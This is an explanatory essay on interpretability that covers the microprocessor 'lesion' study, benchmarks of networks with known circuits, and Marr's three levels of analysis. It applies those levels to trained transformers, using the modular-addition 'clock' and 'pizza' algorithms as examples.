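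The experiments were limited. The simulation ran at about 1,000 clock cycles a second, compared with roughly a million for the real chip, and could not take input from a joystick. The simulated chip therefore never played the games, and all three "behaviours" were only start-up sequences. Jonas and Kording accept that, as a result, their factorisation could not have shown many of the chip's computations. Gao and Ganguli's data were limited in much the same way, because the monkeys reached in only eight directions.

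Starting a game also uses many of the chip's functions at once. Jonas and Kording agree that their lesions would have meant more if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation, because they could have inferred that a lesion that spoiled the sums had damaged the adder. They chose not to write such a program because biologists cannot make a brain perform one isolated computation. This reason is only partly convincing, since neuroscientists can't isolate a computation completely but do design tasks to separate one ability from another, such as reaching from grasping. When a questioner raised this example, Jonas replied that the greater difficulty with brain lesions is that other regions can take over the lost function.

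A good experimenter would also have followed up the first results with a hypothesis. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster imagines stimulating single transistors to learn how they work, then small groups to discover the logic gates, then larger circuits such as adders. Combined with the wiring diagram, these experiments might produce the engineers' hierarchy. Jonas and Kording had already written that they could have looked for adders if they had known that chips contain them. Bird and Layzell also found the parts of their evolved radio quickly once they had guessed what it was. The criticism is sound, but even Benster's approach needs a hypothesis that the standard analyses do not supply. His plan also works only if the system can be divided into modules, and he notes that nobody knows whether such a hierarchy can summarise a brain.

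Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains are variable and have many backup circuits, and evolution has made them highly specialised. A chip can run any program, whereas in the brain, he said, "the software is the hardware". Jonas and Kording answer that many of the differences should make the chip easier to study. It is small, its parts are identical and it always responds to the same input in the same way. They see little reason to expect methods that fail on the chip to do better on a brain.

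Their answer works better for some methods than for others. A lesion to the chip could not reveal a part specialised for Donkey Kong, because everything specific to the game was in the program. A brain or an artificial network stores its skills in its connections, so some of its parts may well be specialised. Jonas and Kording mention single neurons in worms and flies whose loss markedly affects behaviour. The chip is therefore weak evidence against lesion studies of brains. The tuning and Granger results are more worrying, because those analyses treated correlation as function, which is a mistake in any system.

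### Testing the tools on artificial networks

An artificial network is as open to experiment as the chip, and like a brain it acquires its abilities by learning. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) proposes testing neuroscientists' methods on these networks. Many of the methods already have close counterparts in interpretability research. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) pairs tools that manipulate living neurons, such as electrical stimulation, with ablations and other interventions on artificial ones. It also pairs tuning curves with tests of how artificial neurons respond to controlled inputs. Studies of regional rhythms would be hard to repeat on artificial networks, since most have no such rhythms.

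Lindsay grades the outcome of each test. The lowest grade is for results that nobody can interpret, and the next is for results that offer some intuition but suggest no new experiment. Results that suggest an experiment rank higher, and those that the experiment then confirms rank highest. Suppose an analysis of a network that reads handwritten digits separates its activity into one part that represents the digit and another that represents visual noise. If that is right, removing the noise part should help the network read the digits. Jonas and Kording did not test their tuning curves this way. Someone who thought a transistor encoded brightness could have changed its state and checked whether the picture became brighter or darker as predicted.

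Lindsay counts it as an advantage that nobody knows in advance how a trained network works. People who know the answer may steer a method towards it, as Jonas and Kording may have done when they picked the number of components that was easiest to interpret. Handmade examples also tend to contain the simple mechanisms people already expect. The drawback is that a successful prediction doesn't prove an explanation correct, because a different algorithm might have predicted the same result.

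Several network studies that Lindsay cites cast doubt on a favourite tool of neuroscientists, measuring the tuning of single units. They found that sharp tuning matters far less to a network's performance than neuroscientists had assumed, and in some cases strong tuning went with worse performance.

### Networks with a known algorithm

Other researchers build networks whose workings they know in advance. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes two ways to do this. One is to compile a short program into the weights of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. The program might compute, at each position in a sequence, what fraction of the letters so far are x. One part of the network marks each x with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, and a later part averages the marks so far. For the sequence a, x, x, b, the marks are 0, 1, 1, 0 and the answers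 are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2.

Compiled weights look unlike those of ordinary networks, so the second way is to train a network to follow the program. The trainers copy one part's activation from a run on a different input into the current run, and adjust the weights until the output changes as the program's output would if the corresponding variable changed. InterpBench, a collection of such networks, also penalises any influence from parts outside the intended circuit. The training doesn't always succeed. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports an attempt to add 30 networks of this kind, of which 21 failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs. The networks available for tests are therefore those for which training worked, and most are very small.

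When researchers know a circuit, they can count a method's mistakes. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses a six-layer transformer trained for this purpose to measure precision, the share of reported connections that are real, and recall, the share of real connections that a method reports. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that only records activity and predicts each part's activations from those of earlier parts. On 16 InterpBench networks, it was about as accurate as leading methods based on interventions. Granger causality, which also relies on prediction, failed on the chip, where the registers and accumulator influence each other. Yin and colleagues, by contrast, already knew that signals in the InterpBench networks run only from earlier layers to later ones.

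In an ordinary network, nobody knows the true circuit, so researchers usually judge a proposed circuit by its faithfulness score. They keep the circuit, replace the signals from the rest of the network, and measure how close the output stays to the original. The replacements may be zeros, averages or activations from another input (resampling). In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked whether the better of two circuits gets the higher score. They made altered copies of known circuits, keeping the size the same, and called a circuit better if its answers on new inputs matched the intact network's more often.

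The scores were often wrong. On ten InterpBench networks, resampling gave the higher score to the worse of two altered circuits in 0.7 to 16.3 per cent of comparisons. Replacing signals with zeros was much less reliable. In one network, it gave the higher score to the worse circuit in 71.7 per cent of comparisons between the known circuit and an altered one, and on average that circuit agreed with the intact network on 61 percentage points fewer answers than the other circuit did.

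The cause is partly a known problem with lesions. Removing the surrounding parts changes the signals that the remaining parts receive, so they no longer behave as they did in the intact network. When Geng and colleagues restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, the ranking was correct in 96. Their own measure of quality is also imperfect, because it too replaces signals, and it checks answers rather than internal steps.

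A close fit can also mislead researchers who are looking for features. They often use sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild another network's activations from a few features at a time. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four types on artificial data with known features. Three of them accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used larger and more realistic artificial data and found a type that rebuilds the data better without learning the true features. These tests supply known features rather than a known algorithm, but they give a reason to distrust any method judged only by how well it reproduces activity.

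Some features are also easier to find than others. *Representation biases* (2025) describes networks trained on several tasks whose internal representations looked very similar to those of networks trained only on the easy ones. Researchers who study what a network represents may therefore find the simple features and miss harder computations that also matter. The factorisation of the chip may have had a similar bias, since a clock affects activity all over the chip and is much easier to detect than an adder.

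When nobody knows the true answer, researchers can at least check that a method doesn't find equally good explanations in a meaningless network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain scan that appeared to show activity in a dead fish, proposes running the same analysis on many networks with randomised weights. If k of B random networks score at least as well as the real one, the probability of getting such a good score by chance is about (k + 1)/(B + 1). If none of 99 random networks scores as well, that probability is about 1 in 100. A method can pass this test and still be wrong about how the network works.

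*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) is the closest reply to the complaint that Jonas and Kording had no hypotheses. The researchers gave AI agents 84 known circuits from InterpBench, with 163 parts in all. An agent observed each part's activity, proposed what the part did, and tested the proposal by intervening. If the test failed, the agent tried another hypothesis.

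The best agent chose the correct role from five general options for 79 per cent of the parts. Always choosing the most common role would have scored 44 per cent. Another agent worked out the overall task for 83 per cent of the circuits. The agents' detailed descriptions of the parts were weaker, with a best average score of 0.59 out of 1, even though the agents had each circuit's location and most circuits had only one or two parts. The stronger agents usually based their first hypotheses on what they had observed. They failed more often in testing, because they planned incomplete tests, wrote code that didn't run, or never settled on a hypothesis that passed.

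## What are Marr's three levels, and how independent are they?

David Marr anticipated what Jonas and Kording found in their chip. He wrote in *The Philosophy and the Approach* (1982), the first chapter of his book *Vision*, that anyone who recorded from single elements of an ordinary computer would be unlikely to find out what each one was doing. Many neuroscientists, including Marr, had hoped that brains would be easier, because researchers had found single cells whose jobs seemed obvious. Marr developed his three levels after he lost that hope.

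### The hope that single neurons would explain vision

In 1953 Horace Barlow found that one type of cell in the frog's retina fired most when a small black disc moved back and forth in front of the eye. A frog shown the same disc would turn towards it, jump and snap, so the cells looked like "bug detectors". Other researchers found cells in the visual cortex that responded to edges, and cells further along the visual pathway that responded to hands. Barlow concluded in 1972 that describing how single nerve cells respond to and influence one another would be enough to explain how the brain controls behaviour.

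Marr's first theory, in 1969, took a similar approach. It treated the cerebellum as a memory for movements, in which each of 15 million large cells could learn more than 200 patterns. In 1982 Marr still thought that something like this might be true, but the theory did not help anyone who wanted to program a mechanical arm. The discovery of hand detectors likewise showed that such cells existed, but not why the brain needs them or how to build one out of simpler cells.

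Marr moved to the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at MIT because he thought the best way to learn what makes a task difficult is to try it. Even finding the edges of objects in a photograph turned out to be hard, because there is often no clear change in brightness at important edges, and textures and uneven lighting cause many changes where there is no edge.

Marr agreed with Barlow that nothing else in the brain is watching the neurons. But Marr argued in *Vision* (1982) that Barlow had left out the problem the neurons solve, and that nobody could understand stereo vision "simply by thinking about neurons". According to *Marr's computational level and delineating phenomena*, Marr wanted to recast the search for mechanisms within a wider framework rather than give it up.

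### From four levels to three

The framework grew out of Tomaso Poggio and Werner Reichardt's research on how flies steer by sight, which distinguished three levels: cells and circuits, algorithms, and the behaviour of the whole animal. Poggio recalls in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* (2012) that he and Marr discussed these levels at length in the spring of 1976, and that Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation.

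*From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (Marr and Poggio, May 1976) proposed four "nearly independent" levels: computation, algorithms, mechanisms and hardware. A few months later, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) illustrated them with the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves of different frequencies. Mathematicians can define the transform without saying how to compute it. Someone with a digital computer will probably use the fast Fourier transform, which proceeds step by step, while someone with a laser and photographic plates will use an optical method that works on the whole image at once. The mechanisms are parts such as adders and memories, and the hardware is the transistors or neurons that make them up.

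Even in this first version, the levels affected one another. The problem determines the computation and the hardware largely determines the mechanisms, but the algorithm has to suit both the problem and the mechanisms. Marr also called the line between algorithms and mechanisms "rather subtle". *Vision*, published two years after his death, has no separate level for mechanisms.

### The cash register

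Marr explained the three levels with a supermarket cash register. At the computational level, the first question is what the machine computes, and the answer is addition. The second is why it adds the prices instead of, say, multiplying them. Marr's answer is that shoppers expect a bill to follow certain rules:

- Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing along with an item costs the same as the item alone.
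- The order in which goods reach the cashier makes no difference.
- Sorting the goods into two piles and paying for each separately makes no difference.
- Returning an item for a refund cancels its price.

Multiplication breaks the first rule, because an item bought along with nothing would be free.

Strictly, these four rules don't define addition, though Marr wrote that they do. A register that charged the cube root of *a*³ + *b*³ for two items priced at *a* and *b* would obey all four, but it would charge about £4.50 for items at £3 and £4. A fifth rule, that raising an item's price by a penny must raise the bill by a penny, excludes it.

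This repair keeps the form of Marr's argument. The rules come from how people shop, so the computation can change if the shopping does. If a shop sells three tins for the price of two, paying for the tins in two separate piles may raise the bill, and a register that only adds will charge the wrong amount.

The algorithmic level covers how the machine represents numbers and what steps it carries out on them. To add 37 and 15 in decimal, it can add 7 and 5, write 2, carry 1, and then add 3, 1 and 1 to get 5, which gives 52. The same procedure works in binary, with a carry whenever a column reaches two, and turns 100101 and 1111 into 110100. Roman numerals have no columns, so they need a different procedure. To add XXXVII and XV, the machine can pool the symbols, replace the two Vs with an X, and then replace the five Xs with an L, which gives LII.

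Each way of writing numbers makes some facts easy to see and others hard to see. Powers of ten are easy to recognise in decimal and powers of two in binary, but each is harder to recognise in the other system.

The implementational level concerns the physical machine. A cash register with wheels, one with transistors and a child with a pencil may all follow the same carrying procedure. Marr also gives the example of a machine that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set. It plays noughts and crosses with a standard algorithm that cannot lose.

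### Matching the views of two eyes

The cash register is an easy example because everyone already knows addition. Stereo vision shows how the computational level can help when the problem is less familiar. A person's two eyes see a scene from slightly different places, so an object appears at slightly different positions in the two images. The brain can estimate depth from this difference, called disparity, but first it has to work out which points in the two images match.

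In *Cooperative Computation of Stereo Disparity*, Marr and Poggio (1976) considered four identical dots in each eye's image. Any dot in the left image could match any dot in the right, which makes 16 possible matches, but only four are correct. People can solve much larger versions of this problem without other clues, as Béla Julesz showed with pairs of images that each look like random dots. When each eye sees one image of a pair, a square appears to float in front of the background.

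Marr and Poggio derived two rules, uniqueness and continuity, from facts about the physical world. A point on a surface is in only one place at a time, so each dot has at most one disparity. Matter holds together in objects whose surfaces are mostly smooth, so disparity varies smoothly almost everywhere and jumps only at the edges of objects.

Suppose the dots are at positions 1, 2, 4 and 7 in the left image and 3, 4, 6 and 9 in the right. Uniqueness still allows 24 ways to pair off all the dots. Continuity favours the only one in which every pair has the same disparity, a shift of two places, as it would for a flat surface facing the viewer.

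The rules apply to marks on surfaces, not to every point in an image. When a goldfish swims in a bowl, light from both the fish and the glass can reach the same point in the image, so that point has no single depth. Marr and Poggio therefore proposed matching features such as edges, which usually belong to one surface or the other.

Their algorithm is a network with one cell for each possible match. Cells that stand for rival matches inhibit one another, and nearby cells with the same disparity excite one another. At each step, a cell is on if

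*S* − 2*R* + *C* ≥ 3

and off otherwise. *S* is the number of active supporters, *R* is the number of active rivals, and *C* is 1 if the cell was on at the start and 0 if it was not. A cell that started on, with five supporters and one rival, scores 4 and stays on. With three supporters and two rivals, it would score 0 and switch off. In one test, the network began in disorder and found the correct layered shape after 14 steps.

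| Level | Question | Cash register | Stereo vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does the system compute, and why? | Addition, because it fits the rules of paying for goods | Matches between two images, under rules that reflect how objects occupy space |
| Algorithmic | Which representations and steps does it use? | Decimal digits, added from the right with carrying | Cells for possible matches, which excite or inhibit one another |
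| Implementational | What physically carries out the steps? | Wheels or transistors | Neurons, or a computer that simulates the network |

Experiments on human vision later convinced Marr and Poggio that the brain does not use this algorithm. They published a different one in 1979 but kept the same computational theory. This is a good example of Marr's claim that the levels are "coupled, but only loosely". But such experiments were unlikely to overturn the theory, because uniqueness and continuity are facts about objects. Only evidence about the brain can show whether it relies on them.

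### Questions about a system, not layers of it

Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) argue in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis* that most commentators discuss what a system computes and neglect why. They illustrate the difference with a brainstem network that helps control the eyes. The network receives signals about how fast the eyes should move and produces signals about where they should point. To do this, it adds up velocity over time, which is called integration. For example, if an eye turns at 100 degrees a second for a twentieth of a second, it moves 5 degrees. The network integrates because an eye's change of position is the integral of its velocity, so any other operation would leave the eye pointing in the wrong direction.

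Bechtel and Shagrir also stress that Marr's levels are different from levels of size. Jonas and Kording hoped to recover a hierarchy of size from the chip, in which each stage consists of smaller parts. Marr's three questions apply at any stage of that hierarchy. For a one-bit adder, we can ask what it computes and why the chip needs it, which logical steps produce the answer, and which transistors carry out those steps. The computational level is therefore not restricted to the whole brain, nor the implementational level to cells.

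Researchers often confuse different meanings of "level". *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* distinguishes levels of organisation, analysis and explanation because people confuse them when they claim to reduce one thing to another. According to *Levels of biological plausibility*, confusion about levels leads to misplaced claims about which data are fundamental.

### What each level adds

Some phenomena need an explanation at one level more than another. Marr attributed the afterimage that people see after staring at a light bulb mainly to the physical machinery of the eye. A line drawing of a transparent cube, which seems to flip between two orientations, needs explaining at more than one level. Part of the explanation must be a network in the brain with two stable states, but few people would accept an account that omitted the fact that the drawing fits two different cubes.

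The algorithmic level has been the most contested of the three. *Thirty years after Marr's Vision* describes how some neuroscientists try to explain behaviour directly from the implementation, while researchers who model people as ideal reasoners about probabilities try to explain it from the computational level alone.

Bechtel and Shagrir reply that the algorithmic level describes ways of organising parts that work in many materials. For example, if X and Y inhibit each other, then over a wide range of conditions they form a switch that needs a strong input to turn on and stays on until the input has fallen well below that strength. Biologists often find this arrangement in the networks that control genes. Someone who knows the principle can predict the switch's behaviour without knowing which molecules X and Y are. Without such principles, researchers would have to simulate every mechanism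 separately, and could explain each one's behaviour only by pointing to the simulation.

The implementation still matters, because not every physical system can run a given algorithm, and many details of the behaviour depend on the parts. The computational level explains why the computation is useful in the system's surroundings. Together, the three levels explain more than even a complete wiring diagram would.

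### Should research start at the top?

Marr compared studying perception only through neurons to "trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers". The shape of a wing makes sense only to someone who knows some aerodynamics. Physiologists can likewise discover from the wiring how a retinal cell responds, but they need a theory of the visual task to explain why it should respond that way. Marr also complained that AI researchers treated a working program as a theory of its task, even though running the program was often the only way to tell whether it would handle a new case. Gao and Ganguli made much the same objection to simulated brains.

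In 1976, Marr called the top level the most important. Poggio (1981), in *Marr's Approach to Vision*, gave a more modest reason for emphasizing it, that other researchers had neglected it. If neglect were the only reason, the top level would need less emphasis once people had started to work on it.

Jonathan Pillow once taught Marr's levels with enthusiasm but later turned against them. In *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework* (2024), he accepts that starting from the problem has worked in simple cases, such as locating sounds. A sound from the left reaches the left ear first, and in 1948 L. A. Jeffress proposed that the brain could locate sounds by delaying the signals from the ears and comparing them, long before there was evidence for such circuits.

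Pillow thinks it is difficult even to state the problem usefully for harder tasks, such as recognising objects. Marr's own methods for vision turned out to be dead ends, and programs that learn from large sets of images overtook them. Neuroscientists also made important discoveries that no theory of the problem had led them to expect, such as grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves.

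This is strong evidence against a rule that research must begin at the top level, but weaker evidence against asking the top-level question at all. Someone who discovers grid cells in the data still has to explain why an animal would benefit from a regular grid.

### How much the hardware matters

The cash register shows that one computation can have many algorithms, and one algorithm many physical forms. But researchers may still need to study the brain to discover its algorithm. Marr and Poggio noted that a digital computer had about three connections for each component, while the mammalian cortex had between 10 and 10,000. Algorithms that need many simultaneous local operations were inefficient on 1970s computers but probably suited brains well.

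Pillow argues that the levels may be impossible to separate in biology. He quotes the neuroscientist Tony Movshon, who said that for anyone who believes "the connection is the computation", Marr was simply wrong. Limits on time and effort also make the levels hard to separate. A housefly begins to change course about 21 milliseconds after something moves in its view, so a method that gave a perfect answer a second later would be useless. Speed is part of the problem the fly has to solve, but its neurons limit how fast it can respond.

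Bechtel and Shagrir accept that the levels constrain one another. The available parts rule out some algorithms, and knowing the algorithm can help researchers decide which features of the environment to examine. Poggio inferred from a higher level to a lower one in his research on flies. His analysis suggested that flies compute an object's movement and position separately, and therefore might use separate neural structures for the two. Marr reported in 1976 that the two computations seemed to depend mainly on different receptors in the eye, and that some mutant fruit flies handled movement normally but not position.

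Poggio later regretted that this side of the work had almost disappeared from the framework. He and Reichardt had believed that people must study nervous systems at all levels at once, and that discoveries at higher levels help experimenters ask the right questions at lower ones. By 2012 he wanted to stress the connections between levels again, and proposed that a theory of vision should make predictions about the computation, the algorithm and the biophysics, so that experiments could test it at each level.

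This is a weaker kind of independence than the 1976 papers suggested. The questions remain distinct, but evidence about one can help answer another.

### Which problem does an animal solve?

A shopkeeper can say what a cash register is for, but nobody can do the same for an eye. Marr expected to find the answer in the environment. Bechtel and Shagrir think he was too optimistic, because the relevant facts about the environment are often not obvious.

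Marr's own account of the housefly shows the difficulty. One of the fly's visual systems steers it towards small moving objects and is tuned to intercept another fly a few inches away. A fly 7 millimetres long, seen from 10 centimetres, covers about 4 degrees of the visual field, as does an elephant 6 metres long at 100 yards. Marr says the fly will sometimes waste energy chasing the elephant or a falling leaf.

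We could say that the system solves the problem of catching other flies and fails when it chases an elephant, or that it solves the problem of turning towards small moving patches, in which case chasing the elephant is a success. Both descriptions fit the same circuit and flight path. Evolutionary history may favour the first, but no recording from the fly's neurons would show which is correct.

Brette raises a related objection in *Marr's levels of analysis and embodied approaches*. Saying that the brain estimates where a sound comes from describes its task in terms an outside observer chose. An animal that only has to turn towards a noise might manage without representing the noise's location.

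Researchers also disagree about whether the top level should describe what a system does or what it ought to do. Bechtel and Shagrir think Marr wanted it to describe, in an idealised form, the function that the visual system computes. Researchers who use probability theory to model thinking usually describe what an ideal reasoner would compute and assume that people come close.

### Three levels, or some other number

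Marr and Poggio began with four levels, and others have proposed both fewer and more. Pillow cites an argument by Corey Maley that analogue computation has only two, because the algorithm and its implementation are the same thing. A kitchen scale, for example, adds the weights of two bags of flour without numerals or carrying digits, and its procedure is hard to describe without describing the scale.

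Poggio's revised list of 2012 has five rows, with learning and evolution above computation. Pillow counts seven levels in the same list because he treats the bottom row, "wetware, hardware, circuits and components", as three. Two of Poggio's colleagues objected to the additions. Keith Nishihara pointed out that learning has its own computational theory, algorithms and mechanisms, and Joel Leibo asked whether evolution was just a particular learning algorithm. Poggio conceded that any complete list would be arbitrary.

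Choosing the number of levels arbitrarily would be a serious fault if the levels were layers of a machine, but it matters less if they are questions, because adding a question doesn't make the old ones useless. Pillow objects that the questions often don't help to classify research. He prefers to distinguish models that describe data from models that show what would be best for some goal.

Máté Lengyel defended the framework in the same debate. According to Mueller and Palmer's *Towards a Computational Model of Reality*, Lengyel argues in his 2024 paper for a pluralistic approach that builds on Marr's original insight. Even Pillow only wants neuroscientists to stop using the three levels as the default, not to abandon them.

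## What do the three levels say about a trained network?

Neuroscientists disagree about how useful Marr's levels are, but some machine learning researchers have adopted them. Some apply the levels to the process that trains a network, and others to the trained network. This choice determines whether "the algorithm" means the training procedure or the procedure the trained network carries out. The choice doesn't arise for a cash register, because it isn't trained.

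### Training algorithm or learned algorithm?

*Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) applies the levels to DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games. At the computational level, its goal is to choose the actions that bring the most reward. At the algorithmic level, it uses Q-learning, a procedure that gradually improves estimates of how much reward each action will eventually bring. The implementational level covers the software, including the architecture of the neural network that produces the estimates and the optimiser that adjusts its weights.

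Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, point out that this analysis leaves open what the trained network represents and what it does with those representations. They apply the levels to the trained network instead. Anyone can list the calculations that lead from input to output, but they consider such a list a trivial answer to which algorithm the network uses. A useful answer requires research. They call the search for what a network represents "semantic interpretation" and the search for the operations it performs on those representations "algorithmic interpretation".

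The claim that two game-playing networks use the same algorithm could refer to the algorithm that trained them or the one they learned. Reading the training code is enough to check the first claim but not the second, because training may have produced different procedures in the two networks. Engineers know the training algorithm of nearly every network but the learned algorithm of very few.

The same criticism can also mean different things under the two accounts. Critics have complained that DQN doesn't really know what a paddle is in Breakout, a game in which the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball. Hamrick and Mohamed show that this could be a complaint about the goal, which rewards points and not knowledge of objects, or about the network's architecture, which may be bad at representing separate objects. For Davies and Khakzar, it would be a factual question about whether one trained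 network has a feature for the paddle and uses that feature to play.

Even within Hamrick and Mohamed's approach, what belongs to each level depends on the system being analysed. When they analyse DQN's visual system alone, the convolutional network goes from being part of the implementation to being the algorithm, and the chips that run it become the implementation. This fits Bechtel and Shagrir's point that Marr's questions apply to a system of any size, but it means that "the implementation" has no definite content until the system is named.

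### A network that adds on a circle

One of the most complete accounts of a learned algorithm is *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 60 + 70 = 130, which leaves 17. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It had one layer, with 512 neurons and four attention heads, which combine information from different positions in the input. The researchers gave it each number as an arbitrary label, so nothing in the input showed that 60 comes after 59.

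The trained network treats numbers as angles, as a clock does. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, because the hand has gone past the top of the dial. On a circle with 113 equal steps, adding two angles gives addition modulo 113 in the same way. The network uses several circles at once. On the circle with frequency *k*, the number *a* has the angle *wa*, where

w = 2πk / 113

so adding 1 to the number moves it *k* steps round.

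One of the network's frequencies is 14. On that circle, 60 lies 14 × 60 = 840 steps from the start, which is seven full turns and 49 steps, or an angle of 156.1 degrees. The number 70 lies 980 steps round, which is eight turns and 76 steps, or 242.1 degrees. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are −0.914 and 0.405 for 60, and −0.468 and −0.884 for 70. It combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

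cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The results are 0.786 and 0.619, the cosine and sine of 38.2 degrees. This is the angle for 17, which is 238 steps around the circle, or two full turns and 12 steps.

The network then gives every possible answer *c* a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the correct answer and lower for the others. On a single circle, some wrong answers score almost as high. At frequency 14, when the correct answer is 17, the answer 25 scores 0.998, because the eight numbers between them take 112 steps, one short of a full turn. The network therefore adds the scores from frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, 17 would score 5, 25 would score 1.40 and 18 would score −1.97.

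Nanda and colleagues found these steps in the weights. The weights that convert each number into activations contain significant waves at only six frequencies, and later parts of the network use five of them. The attention heads and neurons carry out the multiplication. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula built from sines and cosines of a single frequency accounts for more than 85 per cent of the variation in the neuron's activation. The weights that lead from the neurons to the answers reduce almost exactly to ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Along one of these patterns, the activations add up to about

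44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb)

which is close to 44 times the first identity.

The network did much worse when the researchers removed any one of the five frequencies from its scores, but it improved when they removed everything except those five, with its loss falling by 70 per cent. Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas left its accuracy unchanged.

Knowing the algorithm also revealed gradual learning that the network's behaviour had hidden. The network first memorised its training examples and did badly on new pairs. Its accuracy on those pairs then rose suddenly after about 10,000 passes through the training data, an effect researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well earlier versions of the network did with the five frequencies alone, and found that the circular procedure had been developing for thousands of passes before the jump. The jump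 came when training removed the memorised answers.

The table shows both ways of applying the levels to this one network.

| Level | The training process | The trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Reduce the loss on examples of addition modulo 113 | Add two numbers modulo 113 |
| Algorithmic | Gradient descent | Turn numbers into angles, add the angles and score each possible answer |
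| Implementational | The software and chips that carry out the training | Weights that create and combine waves at five frequencies |

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained similar networks to add modulo 59. A standard transformer seemed to add angles, a procedure they named the "clock". A version whose attention did not depend on the input also gave the right answers, but apparently by a different procedure, which they named the "pizza".

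The pizza network also places numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points, which gives a midpoint inside the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 11 and 2 lies in the direction halfway between 12 and 1, about 0.71 of the way from the centre to the rim. The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies in the same direction at 0.26, and the midpoint of 6 and 7 lies in the opposite direction at 0.97. Each pair adds up to one o'clock, and all three midpoints are on one line through the centre, so a network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on. Units that replace negative numbers with zero can easily produce the absolute values this requires, whereas the clock network needs multiplication.

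The pizza has a weakness when two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the dial, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The scores on each circle reflect this:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor shrinks towards zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. The network compensates by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another.

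Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the constant-attention network and found that the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores, compared with about 75 per cent for the clock formula. When they left each network with only its three main circles, the pizza network's accuracy fell to 91.4 per cent, while the clock network's stayed at 100 per cent. They also trained networks with intermediate amounts of attention and found a fairly sharp switch from pizza to clock as attention increased. Some networks may combine the two. Others use neither, since only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles.

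In Davies and Khakzar's terms, the clock and the pizza share a representation but perform different operations on it. Someone who checked the networks' answers to sums would never have noticed the difference, because both networks were always right.

### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of one more general procedure. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem. Since 91 is 7 × 13, each whole number from 0 to 90 has a unique pair of remainders after division by 7 and by 13. For example, 3, 10, 17 and so on leave a remainder of 3 after division by 7, while 10, 23, 36 and so on leave a remainder of 10 after division by 13, and 10 is the only number below 91 on both lists. A network could add modulo 91 by using different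 groups of neurons to narrow the answer down to different lists.

The numbers 59 and 113 are prime, so they cannot be split up like this. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks use approximate lists instead. The calculation above contains one such list. At frequency 14, the closest rivals to 17 were 9 and 25, which are one jump of eight away, followed by 1 and 33, which are two jumps away. Other frequencies have jumps of other sizes and so give different lists, but all the lists are centred on 17.

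The researchers trained networks with one to four layers, with and without attention, and found that neurons in the first layer fitted this description well. Their theory also predicted that the number of frequencies a network needs would grow with the logarithm of the modulus, and their measurements agreed. They compared the clock and the pizza to two programs that search a maze using the same strategy but store their lists of places to visit differently.

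*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, concludes that the clock does not arise naturally at all. The team took a clock network and a pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues and studied all the neurons of one frequency together, using each neuron's summed input before negative values were set to zero. In both networks, two combined variables explained more than 99 per cent of the variation and formed the same filled disc, the pattern expected of a pizza. Hundreds of newly trained networks with constant or ordinary attention gave nearly identical results. Only networks that received the two numbers side by side formed a different shape, a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut), and the disc is a flattened version of it.

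This disagreement is partly about which signals to examine. Nanda and colleagues fitted formulas to the neurons' final activations, which contain products of waves in *a* and *b*. The 2025 work fitted the sums that enter the neurons, which contain separate waves for each number. Replacing negative sums with zero can turn these separate waves into something close to the products.

The new results make it much less likely that the two networks work in unrelated ways. But the networks still differ, since Zhong and colleagues' clock network survived the loss of its extra circles better than the pizza network did. Someone would need to know about this difference to edit the networks, but not to understand their general strategy.

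McCracken and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers disagreed partly because they compared networks without separating levels of abstraction. They place their own procedure at Marr's computational level, but it describes how the networks add rather than what they compute or why. It seems more natural to distinguish coarser and finer descriptions within the algorithmic level. Whether two networks use the same algorithm then depends on how much detail we agree to ignore.

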